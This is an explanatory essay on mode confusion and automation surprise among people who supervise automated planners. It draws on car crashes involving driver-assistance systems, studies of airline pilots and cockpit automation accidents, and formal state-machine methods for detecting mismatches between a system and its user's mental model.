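# Mode confusion and automation surprise when non-experts supervise adaptive planners

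## What a supervisor of an automated planner has to know

Mode confusion is a mismatch between the rules an automated system is following and the rules its user thinks it is following. Automation surprise occurs when the user notices that the system has done something unexpected or failed to do something expected. Researchers began studying both in airline cockpits in the late 1980s, and later in cars that steer and brake automatically. Today people may have to supervise a car, an automated insulin pump or a self-adjusting heating system with little or no training, and some of these systems change their behaviour after they are sold.

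A crash in Florida illustrates what such a mismatch can look like and how hard it is to establish afterwards. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot combines cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the car ahead, with automatic lane steering. Cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee used the accelerator to reach 62 mph. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), recorded that the dashboard then displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. The car kept steering for a little over a minute. McGee dropped his phone, reached down for it, drove through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides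 Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

McGee testified that he had thought Autopilot would stop the car for a parked vehicle. He also testified that he knew the car would not stop in all circumstances and that driving safely remained his job. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator disabled the car's braking and whether McGee had read the owner's manual. In August 2025 a jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee, as ConsumerAffairs reported in *Jury blames Tesla software in Florida death*. Tesla said it would appeal.

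Other drivers also seem to have expected too much. When NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its long investigation of Autopilot, its *EA22002 Close Resume* described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Investigators counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

### Planners, modes and mental models

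A planner is an automated system that chooses sequences of actions towards a goal. A simple example is a car that works out when to brake and how far to turn the wheel to stay in its lane behind slower traffic. An adaptive planner's choices change with context, learning or updates. The supervisor sets the goal, watches the system and has to step in when it goes wrong. A supervisor with no professional training on the system is a non-expert user. SAE International, an engineering body, grades car automation by how much it leaves to the driver. Level 2 automation, such as McGee's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. Level 3 automation drives by itself under set conditions, and the driver must take over when the system signals them to.

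A mode is a setting or internal state that determines which rules a system follows, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (2025) mentions text editors, whose keys do different things in different modes, as an early subject of mode confusion research. McGee's Tesla had a mode in which it steered and braked and, if the dashboard message was accurate, another in which it steered but did not brake. When he pressed the accelerator to go faster, he switched the car into the second mode as a side effect.

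An indirect mode change is one that the system makes, or that conditions trigger, without a direct command from the user. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) describes an example in a robotic wheelchair for disabled and elderly people. The user points the joystick ahead, and when the wheelchair meets an obstacle, it steers around it. A user who hasn't noticed the takeover will probably leave the joystick where it was, and would then find the chair on the wrong track once past the obstacle. An extra software feature corrects this by steering the chair back to its original heading.

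A mental model is the set of working beliefs about a system's behavior that a user relies on to predict what it will do. The model is usually incomplete, and it changes. Bredereke and Lankenau point out that people learn and forget, and that in the middle of a task they work with a simplified version of what they know.

Following earlier cockpit research, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) argue in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* that mode awareness includes knowing which mode is active, how well the system performs in that mode, and what the driver still has to do. A user can therefore be confused about which mode is active, or can know the mode but misunderstand how well the system performs in it or what it leaves to the user.

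Writers use "mode confusion" and "automation surprise" in different ways. Kim and colleagues extend "mode confusion" to drivers who know the mode and what it demands of them but still fail to act accordingly. Bredereke and Lankenau call any clash between perceived behaviour and expectation an automation surprise, and reserve "mode confusion" for clashes that are relevant to safety. It seems more useful to use "mode confusion" for the false belief and "automation surprise" for the event of noticing, because a long time can pass between the two.

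### False beliefs, surprises, overreliance and failures

People can have a false mental model of a system for years without discovering the error or having any trouble from it. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, checked the answers of 1,487 US car owners against a catalogue of standard equipment and found that 29.4% of them believed their car had no lane-keeping assistance although the catalogue listed it as standard.

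In an automation surprise, the supervisor discovers that their belief about the automation was false. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes cockpits where the crew's belief had already become false, often through a mistaken input or an indirect mode change. Crews generally did not notice this from the displays, but only when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun its descent or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Similarly, Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drivers discovered that the automation was off when the car failed to slow down. A surprise is useful because it ends the false belief, but how useful depends on how much time remains to act.

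Overreliance is a different fault, which means depending on automation beyond what it can do, whether or not the user knows which mode is active. In February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph in San Antonio, Texas, hit a stationary Honda and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver correctly told police that BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, was on. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, attributed the crash to the driver's distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and the distraction to overreliance on the system.

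Above 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle its sensors have never detected moving, and the owner's manual does not state this rule. The driver declined the NTSB's interview requests, so it is unclear what he believed about stationary cars. He may have known which mode was active but relied on it too much because he misunderstood its rules.

Plain system failure is the reverse of mode confusion, because the user's model is right and the machine departs from its own design. For example, a cruise-control radar fails without warning, and a car that has always braked for slower traffic does not brake. To the driver, this may feel just like discovering mode confusion. McGee believed afterwards that Autopilot, the emergency brake and the collision warning had all malfunctioned. Designers tend to take the opposite view. When Woods and Sarter presented aviation designers with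 breakdowns between crews and automation, one stock reply was that the system had "performed as designed". That can be true without excusing a design that no ordinary user would have guessed.

The Key Largo crash is hard to classify. McGee's testimony about parked cars suggests a false belief about the rules, while his reaching for the phone suggests overreliance. His own explanation was failure. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, attributed the crash to both complacency and confusion, though she conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confuses users. Alan Moore, another plaintiffs' expert, accepted that phones distracted drivers before Autopilot existed. Other drivers have also run the same stop sign without it. The classification matters because the remedies differ. A clearer dashboard message might have helped a confused driver, but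 is unlikely to have helped one who was looking at the floor.

### What the job consists of

A supervisor has to know the system's present state, predict its next action, recognise a bad action and intervene in time. Novakazi et al. (2025) report that studies of drivers have repeatedly found cause for concern in similar areas: how well drivers understand the system's limits, whether they know which mode is active, and whether they can intervene when needed. Some of the supervisor's tasks depend more on a mental model than others.

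A good display can show a supervisor which mode the planner is in, but the supervisor needs a mental model of the planner to know what that mode implies. A "hands-free" icon, for example, does not show that a car travelling at 70 mph will not respond to a stationary vehicle.

Prediction depends on the model almost entirely. Unless the planner displays its intentions in advance, the supervisor has nothing else to predict from.

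A supervisor needs only ordinary competence to recognise a plainly wrong action. For example, any driver who is looking can see that the car is steering towards a barrier. Omissions are harder to recognise, because a car that is not going to brake looks at first like one that has yet to brake. Only a driver who knows when this particular system usually starts to brake can tell the difference early.

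Intervening in time depends mostly on attention and on how many seconds are available. McGee acknowledged that a driver watching the road would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which takes about 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph. Autopilot aborted, with a visual alert, 1.65 seconds before the impact. At that speed, the car was then about 150 feet from the Tahoe. A supervisor who watches the road therefore has much more time to act than one who waits for an alert. A mental model still matters a little at this stage, because the supervisor must know what the controls do in the present mode. In the road trial by Kim and colleagues, three of the 16 drivers unintentionally switched Level 2 off with the pedals and did not understand why it had gone off.

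### Pilots and non-expert users

Much of what researchers know about these tasks comes from studying professionals who train for them. Airline pilots get transition training when they move to a new type of aircraft and recurrent training after that. They fly with a second pilot who can catch a misreading, and their airline has policies on when to use which functions. But training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a number of basic modes and that pilots learned the rest in service, and commercial pressure was reducing training time. Trained crews still lost track of what their automation was doing, though Woods and Sarter credit the crews' expertise with stopping most such episodes before they became accidents.

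Car owners have almost none of this. Most drivers neither seek nor receive formal instruction on partial automation and learn mainly by trial and error, according to the AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025). Mohammad and colleagues, citing earlier studies, note that dealers typically explain the systems briefly, if at all. Many owners never open the manual. Nobody tests owners a year later, and passengers have no duty to cross-check the dashboard. The lack of instruction partly reflects owners' preferences. In the AAA Foundation's focus groups, drivers liked learning in the car but rejected the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff.

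McGee's record shows how inattentive driving can continue without recurrent checks. In three months of ownership, he received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He frequently pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and kept using Autopilot. Tesla recorded all this but gave him no additional training and did not significantly restrict his use of the system. An airline with comparable data on a pilot would presumably have called the pilot in.

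A car probably has fewer modes to learn than an airliner, but a driver on a motorway has only seconds to work out what the automation is doing, while a crew at cruising altitude may have minutes.

### When the planner itself changes

Everything described so far could happen with a machine whose rules never change. An adaptive planner's behaviour can also change, in three ways. It can depend on context, as with the Ford's cruise control, which may slow for a stationary car at 60 mph but will not at 70. The planner can learn from its user, so that two initially identical devices come to behave differently in two households. Or the maker can send out an update that makes a user's correct belief about the planner false overnight.

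Older theory did not account for adaptive planners. Bredereke and Lankenau compare the user's mental model with a written set of requirements for the system. They assume that the mental model stays stable over time, which they call a rather strong assumption, and say that one must reassess whether confusion exists each time the model changes. With an adaptive planner, the requirements may change too, so a user can fall into mode confusion without having forgotten or misread anything.

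There is some reason to expect harm when a planner changes. Woods and Sarter found the potential for surprise greatest where a system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about the system's current and next actions is weak. A change to the planner can easily open new gaps, and an owner who learns by trial and error will discover them when the planner does something unexpected. But changes could also reduce surprise. A planner that adapts to its user's habits might end up doing what that user expects, and an update might remove a source of confusion such as an unstated speed threshold.

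Behaviour that shifts with context, learning or updates may make a planner harder to supervise safely. It might undermine the supervisor's mental model, by making true beliefs false or by preventing firm ones from forming. It might also reduce the supervisor's attention while leaving those beliefs intact, if a planner that keeps improving gives people less and less reason to watch it.

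## How trained pilots lose track of automation with fixed rules

An airliner's flight management system is a planner that flies the aircraft along a programmed route. It does not learn from its pilots, and its rules change only when the airline installs new software. Pilots still misjudge it after training and thousands of hours of use. Their errors are a baseline for comparison with cases where the supervisor is untrained or the planner's rules change as it learns.

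### What the system does and how its modes interact

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe the automation on the Boeing 737-300. For a long stretch of flight, the pilot types a route into a keyboard unit, with target altitudes and speeds along the way. The pilot then switches on lateral navigation (LNAV) and vertical navigation (VNAV), and the aircraft follows the sequence without further input. When air traffic control asks for a quick change, the pilot can instead dial a single heading, altitude, speed or rate of climb into a separate panel and select a simpler mode to reach that target. An autothrottle can manage engine power. Abbreviations on the pilots' main flight displays show which modes are active.

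The automation gives pilots many options. For example, they can change altitude in at least five ways, each with its own rules about what the engines and the nose of the aircraft do.

The modes also affect one another. An altitude dialled into the panel limits what VNAV can do, so if the pilot programs a descent but forgets to dial in a lower altitude, the aircraft flies level past the point where it should have started down and loses speed. Some entries that seem related are independent. Lowering the cruising speed on one page of the keyboard unit does not change the descent speed on another, so the aircraft may speed up at the start of the descent when the pilot expects it to slow down.

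### An indirect mode change, step by step

*The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes an indirect mode change that can happen on Boeing aircraft during a descent. The crew has programmed a path that crosses certain points at certain altitudes, and the aircraft is following it in a mode labelled VNAV PTH, in which the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to stay on the path and the speed may vary within a tolerance.

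If an unexpected tailwind pushes the aircraft's speed past the tolerance, the system switches to a mode labelled VNAV SPD, in which the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to control speed instead. The aircraft then descends less steeply to stop accelerating, and drifts above the path.

The display changes from "PTH" to "SPD", but the pilots have not pressed anything and have no particular reason to look. They still expect to cross the next point at the programmed altitude, but the aircraft will probably miss that altitude and may miss later ones too. The error goes unnoticed until a pilot or an air traffic controller sees that the aircraft is at the wrong height. The FAA quotes one pilot who had not realised that altitude restrictions stop applying in a speed-mode descent.

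A similar switch can occur in a climb. In vertical speed mode, the pilot sets a rate of climb. If that rate is too steep, the aircraft slows down, and the system reverts to a "level change" mode that protects its speed. The rate of climb can then change dramatically even though nobody has touched the controls. When Sarter and Woods surveyed pilots about surprises, they received 28 reports of uncommanded mode changes, and this switch from vertical speed to level change was the most common kind.

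Automation that changes its own mode also changes the kind of error people make. Someone who is wrong about a text editor's mode does no harm until they press a key, an error of commission whose effect usually appears at once. A flight management system can run for a long time without input, so a crew that is wrong about its mode can get into trouble by doing nothing, which is an error of omission.

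Errors of omission are harder to catch for several reasons. A pilot who fails to intervene lacks the natural moment to check the result that follows a button press. Pilots also don't watch the mode labels continuously. Sarter and Woods explain that pilots look when they expect a change, so they are likely to miss an unexpected one. A wrong setting may also have no visible effect until much later in the flight.

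One crew told Sarter and Woods that air traffic control had instructed them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and that they had not updated the cruising altitude in the computer. The effect appeared much later, when the aircraft reached the displayed start of its descent and stayed level. By the time the pilots worked out why, the speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to regain the path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

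### What pilots knew about their own system

In the late 1980s Earl Wiener, a researcher on cockpit automation, surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757. About 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Wiener found that the most common questions in such cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

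Sarter and Woods then asked 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe their surprises in detail. They sent out 887 questionnaires and got 135 back. Pilots who had been surprised were presumably more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence about the kinds of surprise than about their frequency. Vertical navigation was a major source of trouble. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, and so could not always anticipate or understand what the aircraft did to follow it. A team at MIT later found a similar pattern in 184 incidents involving mode awareness, 74% of which concerned vertical navigation, according to Aviation Week's *Incidents Reveal Mode Confusion*.

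Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews train for the 737-300. The crews soon mastered the basic procedures, but late in the course many pilots still did not fully understand how the system worked as a whole. Some could describe what the autothrottle did in a normal take-off but struggled to apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

The researchers then tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were about to finish their training on that aircraft. Each pilot flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco with an instructor, who played both the second pilot and air traffic control. The scenario included routine tasks, unusual events and questions about what the system would do next.

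Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the main routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse on other questions:

| Task or question | Pilots who failed to give a full, correct answer |
|---|---|
| Abort a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 16 of 20 |
| Predict the two main mode labels during the take-off run | 15 of 20 |
| Give the height at which go-around mode becomes available | 15 of 20 |
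| Name all three ways to leave approach mode on final descent | 17 of 20 |
| Explain how the system controls speed in a VNAV path descent | 11 of 20 |
| Explain how the system controls speed in a VNAV speed descent | 12 of 20 |
| Explain the effects of losing the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet | 46% |
| Explain the effects of losing the signal below 1,500 feet | 85% |

The aborted take-off produced the most worrying result. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle first. Sixteen pilots left out that step. Of the four who included it, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

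The glideslope is a radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. When the experimenters cut the signal, the glideslope indicator vanished from the display in front of the pilots, and some took several minutes to notice. Seven pilots did not know any way to leave approach mode, which they might have to do quickly to avoid another aircraft.

Experience helped with some tasks. All six trainees, but only five of the 14 experienced pilots, failed to say what happens when a pilot orders too steep a climb in vertical speed mode. Five trainees and only two experienced pilots forgot, at least once, to activate a mode that would act on a new target they had entered. But five experienced pilots engaged approach mode without first dialling in a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

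The study shows that pilots could operate the system competently every day without knowing important facts about it. Some were unaware of these gaps, and one commented afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The figures do not measure how often pilots fail in service. The sample was small, and Sarter and Woods built the scenario around weak spots they had already found. Several answers were descriptions of what a pilot would do, and a pilot might do better or worse in a real emergency.

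A later, larger study had similar results. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain written examples of puzzling behaviour by automation that was working properly, and analysed 178 pilots' answers. In the easiest case, an aircraft turned too sharply towards the radio beam that marks the line of the runway and overshot it, a problem that a pilot flying by hand would also face. For this case, 83% of the pilots gave only acceptable explanations. The share fell to 29% when an aircraft did not follow a correctly entered change of runway, and to 21% when an aircraft missed its altitude restrictions in a vertical navigation (VNAV) descent.

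### Three ways to be wrong in an accident

In one of Mauro and colleagues' cases, the pilot dials in a new altitude during "altitude capture", the phase in which an aircraft is about to level off at its target. The aircraft then keeps climbing without levelling off. About half of the pilots could explain why.

A change of target in the same phase seems to have contributed to a crash near Bangalore in February 1990. An Indian Airlines Airbus A320 was approaching the airport when it entered a mode called open descent, in which the engines idle, the autopilot lowers the nose to hold the selected speed, and the system ignores any programmed altitude limits. The aircraft sank too fast and hit the ground short of the runway, killing 92 people.

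Sarter and Woods describe three ways a pilot could enter open descent. Two involved pulling a knob. The third, which is apparently what happened, was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. A pilot who did not realise the aircraft was that close would have expected only the number in the altitude window to change, and would have had little reason to check for a new mode. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods relied partly on a press account of the investigation, and they inferred what the pilot believed.

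In the Nagoya crash, the pilots fought the automation directly. On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was flying an approach by hand, with the autothrottle on, when the crew accidentally activated go-around mode, which is for abandoning a landing and climbing away. According to David Learmount in *Flight International*, engine power rose and the crew pulled the throttles back. They then switched on the autopilot, which raised the nose as go-around mode required, and they pushed hard on the control column to force the nose down.

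The autopilot stayed on because it was in go-around mode, the only mode in which pushing that hard did not disconnect it. European certification rules required this exception to keep pilots from accidentally interrupting an automatic climb after a blind approach. While the pilots used the elevators to push the nose down, the autopilot moved the much larger horizontal stabiliser to bring it up. By the time they disconnected the autopilot, the elevators could not overcome the stabiliser, which the crew did not reset by hand. An automatic anti-stall function then added power, which raised the nose further. The aircraft reached a nose-up angle of 52 degrees, stalled and hit the ground tail first, killing 264 people.

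Learmount inferred from the crew's actions that they did not realise go-around mode was active. They may have known but expected it to follow the same rule as the other modes. Either mistake would count as mode confusion, but a clearer mode label would have helped only with the first. European regulators dropped the exception in March 1996 because of the accident.

The crew of a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 had little chance of understanding what their aircraft was doing, because Boeing had not told pilots about a function called MCAS or described it in their manuals. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. On the Lion Air flight, a faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly, and all 189 people on board died. Pilots learned about MCAS after that crash,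 but a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after a similar false signal, killing 157. Crews need to know about such a function, but knowing may not be enough when it activates wrongly close to the ground.

### What the regulator found in 1996

The Nagoya crash prompted the FAA to review the cockpits of highly automated airliners. Its team studied accident and incident reports and met airlines, manufacturers, researchers and pilots' associations. It heard concerns about mode awareness for every aircraft type it examined, and concluded that automation surprises were happening too often. The problem was not confined to one manufacturer or airline.

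Much of the team's criticism concerned the displays. Mode labels were small abbreviations, some visible only briefly, and were less conspicuous than the graphics for speed, height and attitude. The same label could mean different things in different situations. Manufacturers used different names for similar modes, so a pilot who changed aircraft had to learn new names. There were also too many modes. No airline that commented on the issue used all of them, but each existed because some customer wanted it.

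The team also criticised some airlines for teaching pilots little or nothing about the vertical modes. It warned that pilots who do not understand the principles of a system will build their own model from what they see it do, which may be wrong. The report made 51 recommendations, according to Hansard (1997), the record of the UK Parliament. They included clearer guidance on when an autopilot will change mode by itself, and a review of autopilots that could put an aircraft into a dangerous state.

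The review is a substantial collection of expert opinion and incidents, but it does not include a rate of mode confusion. It is also not fully independent of the earlier research, because Woods and Sarter took part in both. The team acknowledged that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the previous generation, so automation could have been confusing pilots while still preventing more accidents than it caused.

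### How often surprises happen and how much harm they do

The best estimate of how often automation surprises pilots comes from *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017), a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. Pilots experienced about three surprises a year on average. Fewer than 10% of surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, so a typical pilot would have one of these roughly every three or four years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods of over eight hours.

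*Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) draws on the same survey, in which pilots described their most recent surprise. The paper reports only one case of damage to an aircraft among about 180. In 89% of cases, the pilot who answered the survey had noticed the problem personally. These figures offer limited reassurance, because pilots could not report cases in which the crew was wrong about the mode and landed without ever finding out.

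Incident reports show worse outcomes, as expected, since pilots tend to file them when something has gone wrong. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed 234 surprises that US airline crews reported to a national safety database in 2012. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed. When an aircraft went off course, air traffic control spotted it before the pilots 63% of the time. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when pilots are busiest.

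Trippe and Mauro also found that surprises have many causes. An unexpected mode change was the surprising event in only ten cases, although mode changes may have contributed to others in which the crew first noticed the aircraft's movement. Of the cases the researchers could trace to a cause, 66% involved a pilot's error in operating the system, but about half of those errors happened while the pilot was trying to follow an air traffic control instruction. Other surprises began with faulty equipment, and in those cases the pilot's mental model may have been accurate.

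### Weak feedback or wrong mental models

De Boer and Hurts conclude that surprises reflect the complexity of the system and its interface rather than errors in pilots' thinking. This fits the design researcher Donald Norman's 1990 argument that the main problem with automation was poor feedback. If Norman is right, better displays should prevent more surprises than better training would.

There is good evidence that feedback was weak. The pilots in the simulator who overlooked the lost glideslope signal were looking straight at the display, but the only cue was that something had disappeared. The Dutch survey is harder to interpret. In 63% of cases, pilots named a system malfunction as a cause of the surprise. Because aircraft systems are reliable, *Models of Automation Surprise* treats these answers as signs that pilots misunderstood the system. That is plausible, but nobody checked what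 had happened on the flights. Only 38 pilots blamed trusting the automation too much, though people may be slow to recognise or admit their own complacency.

The written test by Mauro and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of wrong or incomplete mental models. The pilots had no display to misread and no time pressure, yet most could not explain the VNAV case. Poor feedback and faulty mental models also make each other worse. Sarter and Woods point out that pilots who get poor feedback have little chance to discover and correct their mistaken beliefs. In the VNAV case, the computer does not show the calculations that determine whether the aircraft will meet its restrictions, so even an attentive pilot could fly for years without learning how they work.

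Professional users can therefore become confused by rules that do not change, and more flying does not reliably fix this. In Mauro and colleagues' study, captains had spent an average of about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and first officers about 2,100, but neither rank nor hours predicted how well a pilot explained the cases. Sarter and Woods's survey gave an early sign that rules that vary can also cause problems. The airline was flying with three slightly different versions of the flight management software at the time, and the researchers received 54 reports of the computer rejecting what pilots typed. The most common reason was that the correct format for an altitude restriction depended on the version installed.

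## Mode confusion as a mismatch between two state machines

In the late 1990s, computer scientists began using programs to search for mode confusion. They wrote a system's rules and its user's beliefs in the same notation, then had a program find situations in which the two disagreed. This method can expose a confusing design before anyone flies or drives the system. It also shows which assumptions no longer hold when a system's rules can change.

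The usual notation is a state machine, which consists of the states a system can be in, the inputs it can receive, the transitions that give the next state for each state and input, and the outputs a user can observe. *Models of Human-Automation Systems* (Barshi, Degani and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with a reading lamp. The lamp has two states, off and on. Pressing the switch is the input that turns it on, and the light is the output. If the switch fails to latch, the lamp stays off. The user cannot see the latch, so to the user the same press sometimes works and sometimes does not. A machine is non-deterministic if the same input in the same state can have more than one result.

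In *Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, Pradhan, Pai and colleagues (2021) diagrammed a generic adaptive cruise control with five states: off, on but not engaged, engaged on a clear road, engaged behind another vehicle, and temporarily overridden by the driver. They listed 17 transitions, including three that leave the state unchanged. Two of the 17 happen without any driver action, when a vehicle ahead appears or leaves. The researchers also drew diagrams for five popular cars and found that the possible transitions and the actions that trigger them varied between cars.

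The user's mental model can be written as a second state machine, usually with fewer states. A smaller machine can be good enough. For example, a driver can treat "engaged on a clear road" and "engaged behind another vehicle" as one state called "cruise control is on" and rarely go wrong. Mode confusion is possible if some sequence of inputs leaves the two machines in states that differ in something the user needs to know. The user needs to know the elements of mode awareness described earlier and, according to *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), a mode's goals and what will make the system switch to another mode.

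### A lane-keeping system with one unseen transition

A hypothetical lane-keeping system has three modes. In Off, the driver steers. In Steering, the car keeps itself in the lane. In Standby, the system is on but does not steer. A button switches the system from Off to Steering, and from Steering or Standby back to Off. A camera scores the lane markings from 0 to 100, and if the score drops below 60 while the car is steering, the system goes to Standby. Even if the markings improve, it does not steer again until the driver switches it off and on. The dashboard shows the same green icon in Steering and Standby.

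The driver has never noticed Standby, so the driver's model has only two modes, Off and Steering, and a button that switches between them. Suppose the driver sets out with the system off and rests both hands on the wheel, which is enough to hold the car straight on a straight road.

| Step | Input | System's mode | Mode the driver believes is active | Car stays in lane? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver presses the button | Steering | Steering | Yes |
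| 2 | Straight road, markings score 90 | Steering | Steering | Yes |
| 3 | Straight road, markings score 50 | Standby | Steering | Yes |
| 4 | Straight road, markings score 90 | Standby | Steering | Yes |
| 5 | Bend, markings score 90 | Standby | Steering | No |

Mode confusion begins at step 3, when the two state machines stop matching and the driver's belief about who will steer through the next bend becomes false. Nothing the driver can see or feel changes until the automation surprise at step 5, when the car runs straight on towards the edge of the lane. By then the markings are clear again, so the driver has little chance of working out the cause.

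A program can find this problem without trying every possible journey, by working out which pairs of system mode and believed mode can occur. Three system modes and two believed modes make six pairs. If both machines start in Off, only three of these can occur: both in Off, both in Steering, and the system in Standby while the driver believes it is steering. The last pair is the mode confusion, and the shortest sequence that leads to it is that the driver presses the button and the car then reaches worn markings.

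### Running the two machines together

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applied this kind of search to an autopilot, starting from an incident in a NASA simulator study. Air traffic control had cleared a crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain dialled in that altitude, which armed "altitude capture", the function that limits a climb to the selected altitude. As the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off mode and left nothing to stop the climb. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet climbing at about 4,000 feet per minute, and levelled off at about 5,500 after the captain intervened. The only warning of the vulnerable state was that a label had disappeared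 from a small display window.

Rushby's method takes a description of the system, a plausible mental model and a statement of what it means for them to agree. He described the autopilot with two variables, which were the active vertical mode (one of four) and whether capture was armed. The pilot's mental model was a yes-or-no belief about whether the aircraft would stop at the selected altitude. This model agreed with the autopilot if the belief was "yes" exactly when capture was armed or the levelling-off mode was active.

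A program called Murφ then ran both machines together, trying events in different orders until it found a disagreement or ran out of new combinations. This technique is called model checking. In 0.24 seconds, Murφ found the sequence behind the incident: arm capture, approach the altitude, select a rate of climb.

The method also helped test repairs. Two other researchers had found the same flaw by examining a specification by hand. They had suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude, but warned that this might have side effects. When Rushby tried their repair, Murφ found that pressing the altitude-hold button now disarmed capture, contrary to the pilot's model. He reversed that part of the change, and the program found another sequence, in which pressing the capture button a second time no longer stopped the aircraft from levelling off. The search finished without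 an error only after he disabled that button during levelling-off.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could flip the pilot's belief at any moment. This produced many errors, which went away when he added a light showing whether capture was armed, had the modelled pilot check it before every action, and required the two machines to agree only after the pilot acted.

A search that finds no error covers every possible sequence of events in the two descriptions, which no set of simulator trials could do, but it omits anything the analyst left out, such as a pilot too busy to look at the light. Rushby said he aimed to find faults rather than prove their absence. He did not know whether his rules matched the real autopilot, so his result demonstrates the method but is not evidence about the aircraft.

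### When a simpler model is good enough

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann asked how much a user needs to know, rather than assuming a mental model and testing it. Their *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* proposes a formal procedure for generating both an interface and a user manual. The procedure takes a description of the machine and of the user's task, and merges internal states that the user doesn't need to tell apart. The result should never mislead the user and should be as short as possible. The method assumes that the machine is deterministic.

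*Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* (Eom and Lee, 2015) applies a test of this kind to cars. Two internal states can share a label only if the same driver actions are available in both, and each action leads from both states to the same labelled mode. The "standby" label in a common three-mode design fails this test because pressing "resume" restarts cruise control if the driver has braked to cancel it, but does nothing if the driver has just switched it on. A driver who presses the button in the latter case may think that cruise control is active and wait for it to slow the car when another car cuts in.

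A designer can fix this mismatch by showing more modes or by simplifying the machine. Eom and Lee built one version that displayed five modes and another that had only three, because they removed the state before first activation and made the accelerator cancel cruise control, as the brake did. Forty drivers with little experience of cruise control tried both in a simulator, along with a conventional four-mode design. After each event, the experimenter covered the display and asked which mode the system was in. Rates of mode confusion differed significantly between the three-mode design and each of the others, and Eom and Lee concluded that simplifying the machine gave the safer and more acceptable interface. For non-expert users, it therefore seems better to fit the system to a simple mental model than to explain a complicated system accurately.

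A test based on the user's own actions can miss distinctions the user needs. In the lane-keeping example, the button switches the system off from both Steering and Standby, so the test would let them share an icon. They need separate icons because the driver has to steer in Standby but not in Steering. No program can discover this requirement from the buttons, so someone has to include it in the description of the driver's task.

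### A formal definition

Bredereke and Lankenau wanted a definition that did not depend on any particular checking program. They define a system's mode by what it may do in the future, considering only behaviour that matters for safety. By this definition, the lane-keeping system changes mode at step 3, even though the car's movement stays the same until step 5.

Their comparison has to account for things that fail to happen as well as things that happen. They describe each machine by its traces, which are the sequences of events it can go through, and its refusals, which are the events it may fail to perform after a given trace. A trace paired with a set of refusals is called a failure. If *S* is what the user expects and *P* is the system as the user perceives it, there is no surprise as long as

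traces(*P*) ⊆ traces(*S*) and failures(*P*) ⊆ failures(*S*).

In words, the system never does anything the user thinks impossible, and never fails to do anything the user thinks certain. For example, someone who dials a number expects a ringing tone or a busy tone, so neither is a surprise, but silence would be. In the lane-keeping example, the system fails to steer at the bend, which the driver's model does not allow for.

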